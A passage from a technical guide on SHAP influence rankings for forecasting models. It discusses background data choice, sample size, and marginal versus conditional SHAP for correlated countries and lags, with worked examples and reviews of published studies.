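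Many analysts standardise the inputs within each entity, subtracting the entity's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In an ordinary linear regression, this does not remove the advantage of volatile entities, though people often expect it to. If B's standard deviation is 3, its coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the analyst refits the model to standardised data. A's coefficient remains 0.5, and the scores are still 0.40 for A and 0.48 for B. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites an earlier result that importance measures based on shuffling inputs follow the size of the coefficients in linear models with standardised inputs. The scores here also follow the size of the coefficients, which already include each entity's volatility.

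Standardising does change the ranking when it changes the fitted model. A penalised regression shrinks coefficients according to their size, which depends on the scale of each input. A model may also apply one shared coefficient to every country's reading. If that coefficient is 0.3 on raw data, a country with a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.72 and one with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.24. After standardising, the two countries have equal scores.

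Standardising the data can also set the background without anyone noticing. A row of zeros in standardised data represents each entity's own average over the period used to calculate the means, so changing that period changes what the zeros represent.

### What each background compares

In many panel forecasters, each row holds the readings of all countries on one date, so a background is a set of dates. Others use one row per country and date, with the same columns for every country, so the background can also mix countries. The choice between pooled history and one country's history is especially important in this second layout. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 0.5 on inflation, which averages 3% across the panel but 8% in country A. When A reports 8.5%, inflation's SHAP value is 2.75 against the pooled history and 0.25 against A's own.

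| Background | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled history | Why does this forecast differ from the typical one in the panel? | Permanent differences between countries can dominate |
| One entity's history | Why does it differ from what is usual for this entity? | Few rows, and a persistently high level receives little credit |
| Calm period | What makes it differ from normal conditions? | Someone must define "calm", often with hindsight |
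| Recent window | What is new in the data? | Slow changes disappear into the background |
| Single reference date | Why has the forecast changed since that date? | Everything depends on one possibly odd date |

A single date can be useful as the background data. If a bank wants to know why its forecast differs from the one it made before a tariff announcement, it can use the inputs to the earlier forecast as the only background row. If the fitted model is the same, the SHAP values add up exactly to the revision. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that single references are easy to interpret but leave open where to place them, and it cites Google's advice to use one only when an informative reference value exists.

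*Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the comparison group can matter. In one example, a model estimated a goalkeeper's market value. His score of 82 for reflexes raised the estimate considerably when the comparison group was all footballers, raised it less when the group was other goalkeepers, and lowered it when the group was the most valuable goalkeepers. In a credit example, monthly income was the most important input when the background was all borrowers or those who had repaid. When the background was borrowers who had defaulted, late payments and the use of existing credit were more important than income, and the contribution of existing credit use changed sign.

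*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) sensibly concludes that the choice of background data should depend on the question being asked. Merrick and Taly applied this to a rejected loan application. The applicant's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio received almost no attribution when the background was all applications. They received between 0.02 and 0.03 each, out of a predicted default probability of 0.28, when it was accepted applications only.

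An analyst can also select background rows by the model's output for them. Geada and colleagues generated inputs for which a house-price model predicted roughly the lowest price in its training data, so nearly every SHAP value became an amount added to the price of the cheapest home. For inflation, the analyst could use past dates on which the model forecast 2%, the target of many central banks. The SHAP values would then show how much each input contributed to the gap between the current forecast and the target.

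*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead picks background observations that resemble the observation being explained. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares older men with other older men in a health model. This removes irrelevant comparisons, but a background that is too similar also removes the effect. In the linear formula, a background mean close to the current reading gives a SHAP value close to zero whatever the coefficient. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* reports that a background centred on the explained case gives non-zero values only for functions that are strongly curved or have similar outputs on either side of that case. A background of very similar dates is therefore a poor basis for ranking entities.

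Zero and the average are the usual fixed references, and neither is automatically neutral. Zero is a natural value for a stock return but an impossible one for an exchange rate. An average can also be impossible. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a variable for sex, whose mean describes a person who is half male and half female. A variable for whether a country's exchange rate is fixed or floating has the same problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference and that results are highly sensitive to which fixed reference the analyst picks.

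The evidence on time series is less alarming. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* found only small differences between zero and average backgrounds in most cases. Where the difference was substantial, the average did better. Samples of training rows did slightly better still but took much more computation. These scores measured how well SHAP identified the parts of a series that a classifier relied on. Such accuracy tests can't settle the choice of background on their own, because two backgrounds can score equally well while producing different rankings. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies SHAP to models of physical systems, found much the same accuracy for a zero and a mean baseline in two test problems, but warns that the resulting attributions may be uncorrelated.

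### Trends, regime changes and hindsight

A trend can push an entity to the top of a ranking. Suppose B's series rose steadily from 0 to 10 over the training years, and the analyst explains forecasts from the end of that period, when B is close to 10. If the background is the full history, B's mean is 5, and with a coefficient of 0.2 its SHAP value is about 1.0 in every forecast. A, which has no trend, a coefficient of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, averages 0.40. If the background covers only the last year, when B averaged 9.5, B's score falls to about 0.1 and A ranks first. B's score reflects its long-term rise under the full history but only its latest movement under the recent window. Training the forecaster on growth rates or changes also removes the trend, but it produces a different forecaster.

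Regime changes cause a similar problem. If interest rates were near 0% for half the sample and near 5% for the other half, their mean is 2.5%, a level that hardly ever occurred. Every reading is then about 2.5 points from the background mean, so the score mostly reflects the old shift between regimes. A background from the current regime would show the influence of smaller movements now, but it would ignore the shift.

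Analysts who refit a model over time may also change the background each time. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) forecasts the volatility of 11 US stocks, with models refitted before each of five test periods. For the linear models, the background was the mean of the training data used in each refit. The paper warns that pooling the five periods combines explanations from different fitted models and backgrounds. A stock index might have larger SHAP values in one period than in the one before because its coefficient rose, because its readings became more extreme or because the background changed.

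Lis and colleagues also summarised SHAP values separately for calm and stressed markets, labelling the dates with a statistical model fitted to the whole sample. They treat the comparison as descriptive because those labels depend on later data. The same limit applies to any calm-period background defined after seeing how a crisis ended.

Including data from after the forecast date in the background can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. Suppose a country's inflation was 3% in 2019, its average up to then was 2% and the model's coefficient on inflation is 0.5. The SHAP value is +0.5. If the background also includes a later surge that raises the average to 4%, the value becomes −0.5. The larger background is fine for assessing 2019 in light of later data, but wrong for showing what drove the forecast relative to the experience available at the time.

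*Mixing it up* (2024), a study of inflation risks, avoids hindsight by filling hidden inputs only with data from before the forecast date. Its background grows each month, so the reference drifts. A fixed background keeps values comparable over time and also avoids hindsight if it ends before the first explained forecast, but it becomes outdated. For a ranking over a few years, the fixed early background is usually the better main choice, with the growing one as a check. Over several decades, an outdated reference is probably a bigger problem than a drifting one.

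The fitted model can also include information from after the forecast date. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), most uses of SHAP in macroeconomic forecasting fit one model to the full sample and explain forecasts from the same sample. The study instead refitted a random forest at each of 208 monthly forecast dates and explained each forecast using that date's model, once with data as first available and once with revised data. Current consumer-price inflation and payroll growth led both rankings. Inflation in personal consumption expenditures ranked sixth of nine inputs in the real-time version, and its role changed entirely with the revised data. The revisions affected the fitted models as well as their inputs, so the background can't account for the whole change. Still, the background rows should come from the same data release as the readings they replace.

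### How many rows to use

Most users of SHAP software draw a random sample of the training data as the background, and 100 rows is a common size because the official SHAP documentation suggests it. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested whether 100 rows are enough. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 intensive-care admissions from the MIMIC-III database to predict whether a patient would die, then explained its predictions for another 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 backgrounds and ranked the variables by total absolute SHAP value for each one.

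The rankings were compared using two measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, checks whether neighbouring variables appear in the same order. The Jaccard index checks only whether the same variables fall in each quarter of the list.

| Background rows | Agreement on order (BLEU) | Agreement on quarter (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
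| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

The broad groups were fairly stable even with 100 rows, but the exact order still varied with 1,000. Agreement was better at the top and bottom of the list than in the middle. Averaging over 13,476 patients didn't remove the variation, because all the explanations in a run share one background and an error in it affects them all.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated SHAP five times for each of thousands of borrowers, changing the background sample but not the model. With a neural network, two runs for the same borrower disagreed about the three most important inputs in 49% of comparisons when the background sample had 100 random rows, and in 19% when it had 1,600. Even 19% is high, although rankings for single predictions, like these, are generally less stable than rankings over many forecasts.

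Hwang and colleagues also tested k-means, which summarises the training data by the centres of clusters. It produced nearly the same ranking on every run, but that ranking often differed from the one based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the same borrowers, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and only 6% with random rows. Agreement between repeated k-means runs is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right. Geada and colleagues had found that k-means, random rows and all 16,512 training rows gave very similar SHAP values in their house-price example. The two findings are compatible because small changes in values can reorder nearly tied inputs.

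Few studies have tested how background size affects SHAP results for forecasting models. Kim and Park explained one case from each of four time-series datasets, including the S&P 500 share index, using ten different backgrounds. Results varied most when SHAP assigned credit to each cell separately, and less when it assigned credit to windows or groups of cells. Some of this reduction may come from their method of comparison, which spreads the credit for each window or group evenly over its cells.

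Choosing rows also takes more care with time series. Geada and colleagues point out that tutorials often take the first 100 training rows. In data sorted by date, those are the oldest 100 dates. Consecutive rows also repeat much of the same information. If each month's reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between readings, 100 consecutive months estimate the long-run mean about as precisely as three independent readings. Random dates from the whole history represent it much better, though they can't add regimes it never contained.

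Merrick and Taly offer a way to check whether a sample is large enough. The analyst computes a SHAP value against each row separately, divides the standard deviation of those values by the square root of the number of rows, and multiplies by 1.96 to get the margin of a 95% confidence interval. In the bicycle example with 100 rows, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The formula assumes independent rows, so it understates the uncertainty for consecutive dates.

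### Forecasters that need no background

Some newer forecasting models can run with inputs missing, so the analyst can withhold the hidden inputs. Hertel and colleagues built a Transformer that ignores absent groups of inputs by blocking attention to them. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to four large forecasting models pretrained on many series, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. Both approaches avoid unrealistic mixtures of real and background data because they need no replacement values.

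The SHAP values are still comparisons, but the reference is now the model's forecast without the missing inputs. That forecast depends on the model's training, and for a large pretrained model the analyst may know little about the training data. The analyst also can't restrict the comparison to a calm period or to last year, so explicit background data are still better for questions about a particular period.

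### What to disclose and rerun

*OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution. Readers of an influence ranking need to know which dates and entities the background covers, how many rows it has and how the analyst selected them, which release of the data it uses, and whether it changed between forecasts. A label such as "training data" doesn't give these details. Readers also need the mean forecast over the background, which is the value the SHAP values start from. With each entity's mean in the background, and its mean and standard deviation in the explained forecasts, they can tell whether a high rank comes from a trend or from volatility.

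At least two kinds of rerun are worth doing. One draws new random rows from the same population of dates, perhaps five or ten times. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each input's range of ranks and how often it reaches the top three. If two entities keep swapping ranks, the analyst should use more rows or report a tie.

The other rerun changes the background population. A reasonable set of backgrounds is the full history before the first forecast, the latest one or two years before each forecast, and a calm period if the ranking concerns crises. When the rows can mix countries, the analyst should also compare the pooled background with each country's own history. Adding rows can't resolve a disagreement between these backgrounds, because each measures influence against a different reference. In the two-country example, B ranks first against means of (2, 0) and second against (0, 2).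 An analyst with no reason to prefer either reference should publish both results.

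## Handling entities that move together

SHAP replaces the values of hidden players with values from background data, and the analyst must decide whether those replacements should depend on the values of the visible players. Suppose Germany's latest reading is visible and Austria's is hidden. The analyst can draw Austria's reading from its whole history, which gives marginal SHAP, or only from dates when Germany's reading was close to its latest value, which gives conditional SHAP. The two methods would give the same results if the countries' readings were unrelated, but because the readings move together, the methods can produce different rankings for the same model.

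### Why entities and lags are correlated

Countries' data often move together because of a common factor, such as world demand, the oil price or US interest rates. Trade links countries more directly. When German factories cut production, their suppliers in Czechia lose orders. Some shocks, such as a pandemic or a drought, hit a whole region in the same month. Firms share customers, suppliers and lenders, and their share prices respond to the same news.

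Lags of a single series are usually correlated even more strongly. Unemployment changes slowly, so this month's figure is close to last month's. Some of the correlation comes from how statisticians define a series. The annual inflation rates for May and June share 11 of their 12 monthly price changes, so they would have a correlation of about 0.92 even if the monthly changes were independent.

Correlation affects a ranking at two stages. During training, if two countries' series carry nearly the same information, the data barely determine how the model should divide weight between them, so a small change to the sample can shift weight from one country to the other. During explanation, a visible country's series contains information about a hidden one, and the two versions of SHAP treat that information differently.

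### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Let x_S be the actual values of the visible inputs and X_H the values that replace the hidden ones. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S ]

where E is an average over the data. Marginal SHAP draws the hidden inputs from their ordinary distribution. They keep their correlation with one another, because software copies them from the same background row, and lose only their correlation with the visible inputs. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the visible values. Many authors call the two versions interventional and observational.

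The first section's three-country model is f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0c. Suppose each country's reading is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The readings for A and C have a correlation of 0.9, and B's reading is independent of both. All three readings are now 1, so the forecast is 0.7.

For marginal SHAP, the linear formula from the previous section gives values of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. For conditional SHAP, if C's reading of 1 is visible, A's expected reading is 0.9, which the model multiplies by 0.5. The table omits B because it adds 0.2 to every coalition.

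| Visible | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C comes before A in half of all orders and adds 0.45 in those. It adds nothing in the other half, so its conditional SHAP value is 0.225. A adds 0.5 when it comes before C and 0.05 when it comes after, for an average of 0.275. B's value is still 0.2. C therefore ranks above B, even though the model uses B but not C.

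The general formula for two correlated inputs takes only one more step. With coefficients β_A and β_C and correlation ρ, A alone is worth β_A·a + β_C·ρa, because a visible A also predicts C. In the same way, C alone is worth β_C·c + β_A·ρc. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ_A = β_A·a + ½ρ(β_C·a − β_A·c)

φ_C = β_C·c + ½ρ(β_A·c − β_C·a)

The last terms are equal and opposite, so correlation moves credit between A and C without changing their total. In the example, C receives 0.25ρ, which exceeds B's 0.2 when the correlation ρ is above 0.8.

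The ranking also changes when SHAP values are averaged over many forecasts. Mean absolute SHAP is about 0.40 for A, 0.16 for B and 0 for C in the marginal version, and about 0.25 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.18 for C in the conditional version.

With more inputs, the only new ingredient is the expected value of several hidden readings given several visible ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, use the standard result for normal data:

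expected hidden values = μ_H + Σ_HV Σ_VV⁻¹ (x_V − μ_V)

Here μ holds the means, Σ_VV the variances and covariances of the visible inputs, and Σ_HV the covariances between hidden and visible inputs. Chen and colleagues note that a linear forecaster needs only these expected values, because its average output equals its output at the average input.

### Two models that forecast almost the same

Now compare f with a second model that divides A's weight equally between A and C:

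f′ = 0.25a + 0.2b + 0.25c

Both models forecast 0.7 when all readings are 1. Over many dates, their forecasts have a correlation of about 0.98. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the forecasts of f. An analyst could easily arrive at either model, depending on the sample or the fitting method.

| Country | Marginal, f | Marginal, f′ | Conditional, f | Conditional, f′ |
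|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Switching models raises C's marginal credit by 0.25 but its conditional credit by only 0.025. When the two readings are equal, moving weight from A to C moves marginal credit by the full amount and conditional credit by 1 − ρ times that amount. Marginal SHAP therefore clearly distinguishes the two models, but its ranking can change a lot when the analyst refits a model, even if the forecasts hardly change.

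Conditional SHAP has its own source of instability because its values depend on which variables are listed as players. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of players, it received credit even though the model didn't use it, and the model's actual inputs received less.

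The same thing happens with countries. If the analyst leaves C off the list of players, A's conditional value is 0.5, and adding C lowers it to 0.275. If the analyst instead adds two exact copies of A that the model ignores, A and its copies each receive a third of 0.5, or 0.167. B then moves into first place with 0.2, even though the model and the forecast have not changed.

### The case for marginal SHAP

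Supporters of marginal SHAP begin their argument with the unused entity. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter version of the null-player property, called Dummy, which requires that an input receive zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal SHAP satisfies Dummy, but conditional SHAP does not. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because the null-player property applies to the value function. C is worth 0.45 by itself in the conditional game, so it is not a null player in that game.

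*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for the same conclusion. It distinguishes a feature of the world, such as Austria's actual inflation, from the number entered into the program. Features of the world may cause one another, but the numbers entered cause only the output, so changing the number for Austria leaves the number for Germany as it was. The effect of setting some inputs by hand is therefore the average output with the other inputs drawn from their ordinary distribution, which is the marginal value function. The argument does not require knowing how the economies affect each other.

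Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's original theory uses the wrong value function and that the software's "approximation" is correct. Their numerical tests add little support for this conclusion because the tests measure each method's error against marginal SHAP's own formula for a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise an objection that applies to both versions. Even if a model just adds two inputs, equal readings can receive different credit because the inputs' averages differ. Janzing and colleagues reply, reasonably, that an unusual value contributes more to an unusual output.

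Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model of default risk, which they trained on data from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value under each version, then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is almost bound to happen for a linear model, since marginal SHAP measures how replacing an input with its average changes the output. Still, a rejected applicant who wants to change the model's decision needs to know how changing an input affects the output, and a ranking that credits an input the model ignores would mislead them.

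### The case for conditional SHAP

The main argument against marginal SHAP is that it can evaluate the model on off-manifold inputs. It combines today's visible readings with hidden readings from unrelated dates, so the resulting rows may describe conditions that have never occurred. In the three-country example, real readings from A and C differ by more than 1.34 on only about 0.3% of dates. If the analyst fixes A at 1 and draws C independently, 38% of the rows have a gap that large.

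A linear model extends its straight line to rows with implausible combinations of values, which limits the damage. The output of a neural network or a large set of decision trees can be almost arbitrary for these rows, because the model had no training data in that region. According to Chen and colleagues, Christopher Frye and his co-authors raised this objection to "impossible data points" in 2019. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *shapr*, which describes a software package for conditional SHAP, that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

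*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) cites work showing that a developer can also exploit off-manifold inputs to hide a model's bias from its explanations. The model behaves differently on realistic rows than on the rows that the explanation method creates.

Aas and colleagues add a statistical argument for using the conditional average. For someone who knows only the visible readings, it is the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, v(S) measures what we can infer about the forecast from the visible readings. We can infer a great deal from C's reading, even if the model never uses it. Aas and colleagues build this aim into their simulations by scoring methods against the true conditional values, just as Janzing and colleagues build the opposite aim into their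 tests.

Conditional SHAP can also be more useful than marginal SHAP when the model is only a means of studying the data. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. When they fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs, marginal SHAP spread the credit too, so changing the model had much of the same effect as switching from marginal to conditional SHAP.

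According to Chen and colleagues, I. Elizabeth Kumar and co-authors concluded that the existence of two versions of SHAP, marginal and conditional, is an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values in this way. Chen and colleagues disagree, and recommend the marginal version when the aim is to be "true to the model" and the conditional version when it is to be "true to the data".

Those labels are slightly too simple because, as Michiels and colleagues point out, conditional SHAP depends on the model as well as the data. It explains the forecasts of one fitted model, so it can't reveal a relationship that the model failed to learn. They suggest splitting each conditional SHAP value into two parts. When a player joins a coalition, the direct part is the change in the expected forecast from inserting the player's value while the remaining hidden inputs keep their previous distribution.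 The dependence part is the further change from updating that distribution to account for the player's value.

For the model f, C has a direct part of 0 and a dependence part of 0.225, while A has a direct part of 0.275 and no dependence part. The split shows that the model does not use C. A's direct part is smaller than its marginal SHAP value of 0.5 because it still includes the orders in which most of A's reading is already known from C. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither the direct parts nor the dependence parts add up to the forecast.

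The choice depends mostly on what the influence ranking is meant to show. If "influence" means that the model relies on an entity, C should score zero, as it does under marginal SHAP, because deleting its data would leave every forecast unchanged. If the ranking is meant to show which countries' data carry information about the forecast, C belongs near A, but its position is not evidence that the model uses it. Most published rankings come from software that computes marginal SHAP or something close to it, so it is usually right to read them as showing which entities the model relies on.

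### A July 2026 test with correlated lags

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) takes the dispute to lags of a single series. It argues that SHAP and similar methods confuse a reading's direct effect on the forecast with an effect that passes through a later reading. In its tests, each model receives an older reading x₁ and a recent reading x₂. In Scenario I, x₂ equals δx₁ plus random noise. In Scenario II there is no noise, so x₂ always equals δx₁. The three models are

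f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The model f₁ does not use the older reading, but f₂ does. The extra term in f₃ is always zero in Scenario II, so f₃ and f₁ give the same forecast for every input the data can contain. According to the paper, a sound method should give x₁ zero credit under f₁ and f₃ and positive credit under f₂. The paper reports the following scores for x₁.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
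|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask replace hidden readings with values that fit the rest of the series. They avoid false credit but almost entirely miss the real effect of x₁ in f₂.

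In the paper's table, KernelSHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.00 under f₁ and 0.42 under f₂. This contradicts the claim in a figure caption that a marginal score gives x₁ the same value under both models and can't separate them. The table's scores are consistent with marginal SHAP's formula. The coefficient of x₁ in f₁ is zero, so its credit is zero however strongly the lags are correlated. The paper's gradient results imply that the coefficient of x₁ has an absolute size of 0.50 in f₂ and 0.25 in f₃. If x₁ has a standard deviation of about 1, the rule from the previous section (0.80 times the coefficient times the standard deviation) gives 0.40 and 0.20, close to the reported scores.

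The caption seems to be based on a proof in the appendix, which uses a different score. This score measures how far the expected forecast moves when only x₁ is known, which is what x₁ would add if it came first in a conditional SHAP calculation. The proof correctly shows that the score can be equal for f₁ and f₂, but marginal SHAP never conditions on x₁ in this way.

KernelSHAP's only failure in the table is therefore its 0.20 under f₃. This result counts as a failure only under the paper's on-manifold criterion, which requires identical credit for any two models that agree on every input the data can contain.

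A defender of marginal SHAP has good reason to reject this criterion. Janzing and colleagues list a weaker requirement, that two models receive the same credit if they agree on all inputs. It does not apply to f₁ and f₃, which disagree on some inputs. If a statistical office revised the older reading but not the recent one, or a data feed failed, f₃'s forecast would change and f₁'s would not. The score of 0.20 correctly reflects that difference.

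In Scenario II, a method that meets the criterion also cannot show which of the two values a model uses. For example, a fourth model, f₄ = βδx₁, uses only the older value and f₁ uses only the recent one, but they always give the same forecast. The criterion therefore requires identical credit for both models.

The paper's other criterion, conditional separation, requires zero credit for an input that is independent of the forecast once all other inputs are known. It works well in Scenario I, where marginal SHAP satisfies it and conditional SHAP doesn't. It fails in Scenario II because each reading determines the other. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so both must get zero credit, which would leave the forecast's variation from date to date unexplained.

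Real data also rarely lie on an exact line. With normally distributed noise, as in Scenario I, any combination of readings is possible in principle. Two continuous models that agree on all possible inputs therefore agree everywhere, so the on-manifold criterion rules out nothing. A more useful criterion would require nearly equal credit for models that nearly agree on typical data. Marginal SHAP fails that test, as the example of f and f′ showed. This objection is serious if readers treat the ranking as a fact about the economies, but much weaker if they treat it as a description of one fitted model.

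### Grouping correlated entities

The analyst can also change the players to make the results less dependent on the choice of value function. Grouping needs the fewest assumptions. If A and C form one player in the example, the group receives 0.5 and B receives 0.2 with either version of SHAP and either model. The two versions agree because the group is independent of B, so observing one gives no information about the other. Grouping also removes the effect of extra copies of A, because the group still receives 0.5 however many copies it contains.

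When A and C are grouped, the list no longer shows which matters more. An Owen value can divide the group's credit between them, but the split again depends on which version is used. A and C receive 0.5 and 0 in the marginal version and 0.275 and 0.225 in the conditional one. It is often more honest to publish the group's score and add that the data can't separate its members.

Grouping works best when entities form clear blocks, such as the members of a currency union or the firms in one industry. The analyst has to choose a cut-off for correlation, which doesn't always produce clear blocks. France may move with Germany and Germany with Poland, while France and Poland are less closely related. If a world factor drives every country, any strict cut-off may put all of them in one group, which leaves nothing to rank.

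### Removing a common factor first

When one factor drives most of the panel, the analyst can make the factor a separate player. Suppose world demand g explains the whole correlation between A and C:

a = 0.95g + 0.32u_A and c = 0.95g + 0.32u_C

Here u_A and u_C are movements specific to each country. All three components are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Substituting them into the two models turns f into 0.47g + 0.16u_A + 0.2b, and f′ into 0.47g + 0.08u_A + 0.08u_C + 0.2b. The players are now independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Their mean absolute SHAP values are:

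| Player | f | f′ |
|---|---|---|
| World factor | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A's own movements | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| C's own movements | 0 | 0.06 |

B is now the highest-ranked country under both models. Most of A's earlier credit was due to world demand, which had entered the model through A's data.

The analyst can keep the existing forecaster and split each country's reading into a part driven by a common factor and a remainder. The SHAP calculation then treats the factor and the remainders as players, and the analyst adds the parts back together before running the model. Hiding the factor changes the common part of every country's reading at once, which keeps the combinations realistic. Refitting the forecaster on the separate parts is simpler, but the ranking then applies to a different model.

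The factor is the weak point because analysts cannot observe world demand directly and must estimate it. They can, for example, average across countries or use principal components, a method that finds the combinations of series with the most shared movement. The result depends on the number of factors, the countries in the panel and the assumption that each country's link to the factor stays constant. Using data from after the forecast date to estimate the factor also introduces hindsight.

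If demand from one large economy, such as the United States, drives the rest of the panel, the estimated world factor will largely reflect that economy. Removing the factor then takes credit away from the country that may matter most. Analysts should therefore publish the factor's own score and each country's correlation with it, so that readers can see where that credit went.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

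To show which entities carry information about the forecast, the analyst needs conditional SHAP, which requires estimating how the hidden readings depend on the visible ones. The *shapr* package, available for R and Python, offers several ways to do this.

| Estimator | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Draws hidden readings from a normal distribution, given the visible ones | Normal data with fixed correlations |
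| Gaussian copula | Keeps each series' own distribution but links the series as if they were normal | Only the dependence has the normal form |
| Empirical | Reuses training rows, with more weight on those close to the visible readings | Enough similar dates exist |
| Conditional inference trees | Sorts training rows into groups by their visible readings and draws from the matching group | The groups capture the dependence |
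| Variational autoencoder | Trains a neural network to fill in any set of hidden readings | Enough data to train the network |
| Regression | Predicts the model's output directly from the visible readings | The regression is flexible enough; the default is linear |

Economic panels fit all of these assumptions poorly. Correlations between markets often rise in a crisis, so a Gaussian estimator with fixed correlations may estimate hidden readings poorly on the dates that interest a regulator. Panels also have many inputs and few dates. For Jiao's model, which has 188 inputs, the Gaussian estimator would need 17,766 variances and covariances, while twenty years of weekly data supply about 1,040 rows. The empirical estimator has a similar problem, because few past dates resemble today in dozens of countries at once. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest using it when only a few inputs are visible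 and switching to a Gaussian or copula estimator when more are.

The tree method also takes more computation as the number of coalitions grows, because it fits a separate model for each one, and ten players already have 1,024 coalitions. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, avoid fitting separate models by training a single network that handles every combination of visible and hidden inputs. Grouping inputs into fewer players reduces the number of coalitions, and *shapr* supports this. Its forecasting function explains several horizons together, so the analyst doesn't have to repeat the estimation for each one.

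Correlated lags allow simpler estimators because time gives them an order. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) fills in each hidden reading with a linear prediction from the previous time step plus random noise, and applies this method to medical models that predict survival from repeated measurements. For one model on liver-disease patients, marginal SHAP attributed nearly all the influence to the last time step, while the conditional version attributed more to earlier ones. This may not be an improvement, since the model may have relied on the last measurement. In the paper's simulations, the conditional version was closer to the true values for one model and further away for the other.

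In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead generate a whole hidden stretch of a series so that it joins the visible parts smoothly. They tested the method on classifiers of heartbeats and sensor signals, so its value for economic forecasts is still unknown.

A bad conditional estimator can produce a worse ranking than using none. If it overstates the link between two countries, it wrongly shifts credit from one to the other, and the error isn't visible in the final ranking. A sensible minimum is to compute the ranking with two estimators that make different assumptions, such as the copula and tree estimators, and report which entities change position.

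### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

The remaining remedies use causal assumptions, and *shapr* supports two of them. Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but change the value function. They treat each visible reading as if someone had set it, so it can change only the hidden readings that it causally affects. Jullum and colleagues explain that the user must supply at least a partial causal order and say whether there are unmeasured common causes.

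These assumptions can determine the ranking. A correlation of 0.9 between A and C could arise because C drives A, A drives C, or a common factor drives both. For the model f, with all readings at 1, B receives a credit of 0.2 in every case.

| Assumption | Asymmetric: A | Asymmetric: C | Causal: A | Causal: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C drives A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| A drives C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
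| A common factor drives both | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0 |

If C drives A, C always comes first in the asymmetric calculation and receives 0.45, and A receives 0.05 for the part of its reading that C did not predict. If a common factor drives both A and C, changing C would not change A, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. The asymmetric values equal the conditional ones because neither A nor C has to come first. C can therefore rank first or last among the three countries with the same data and model.

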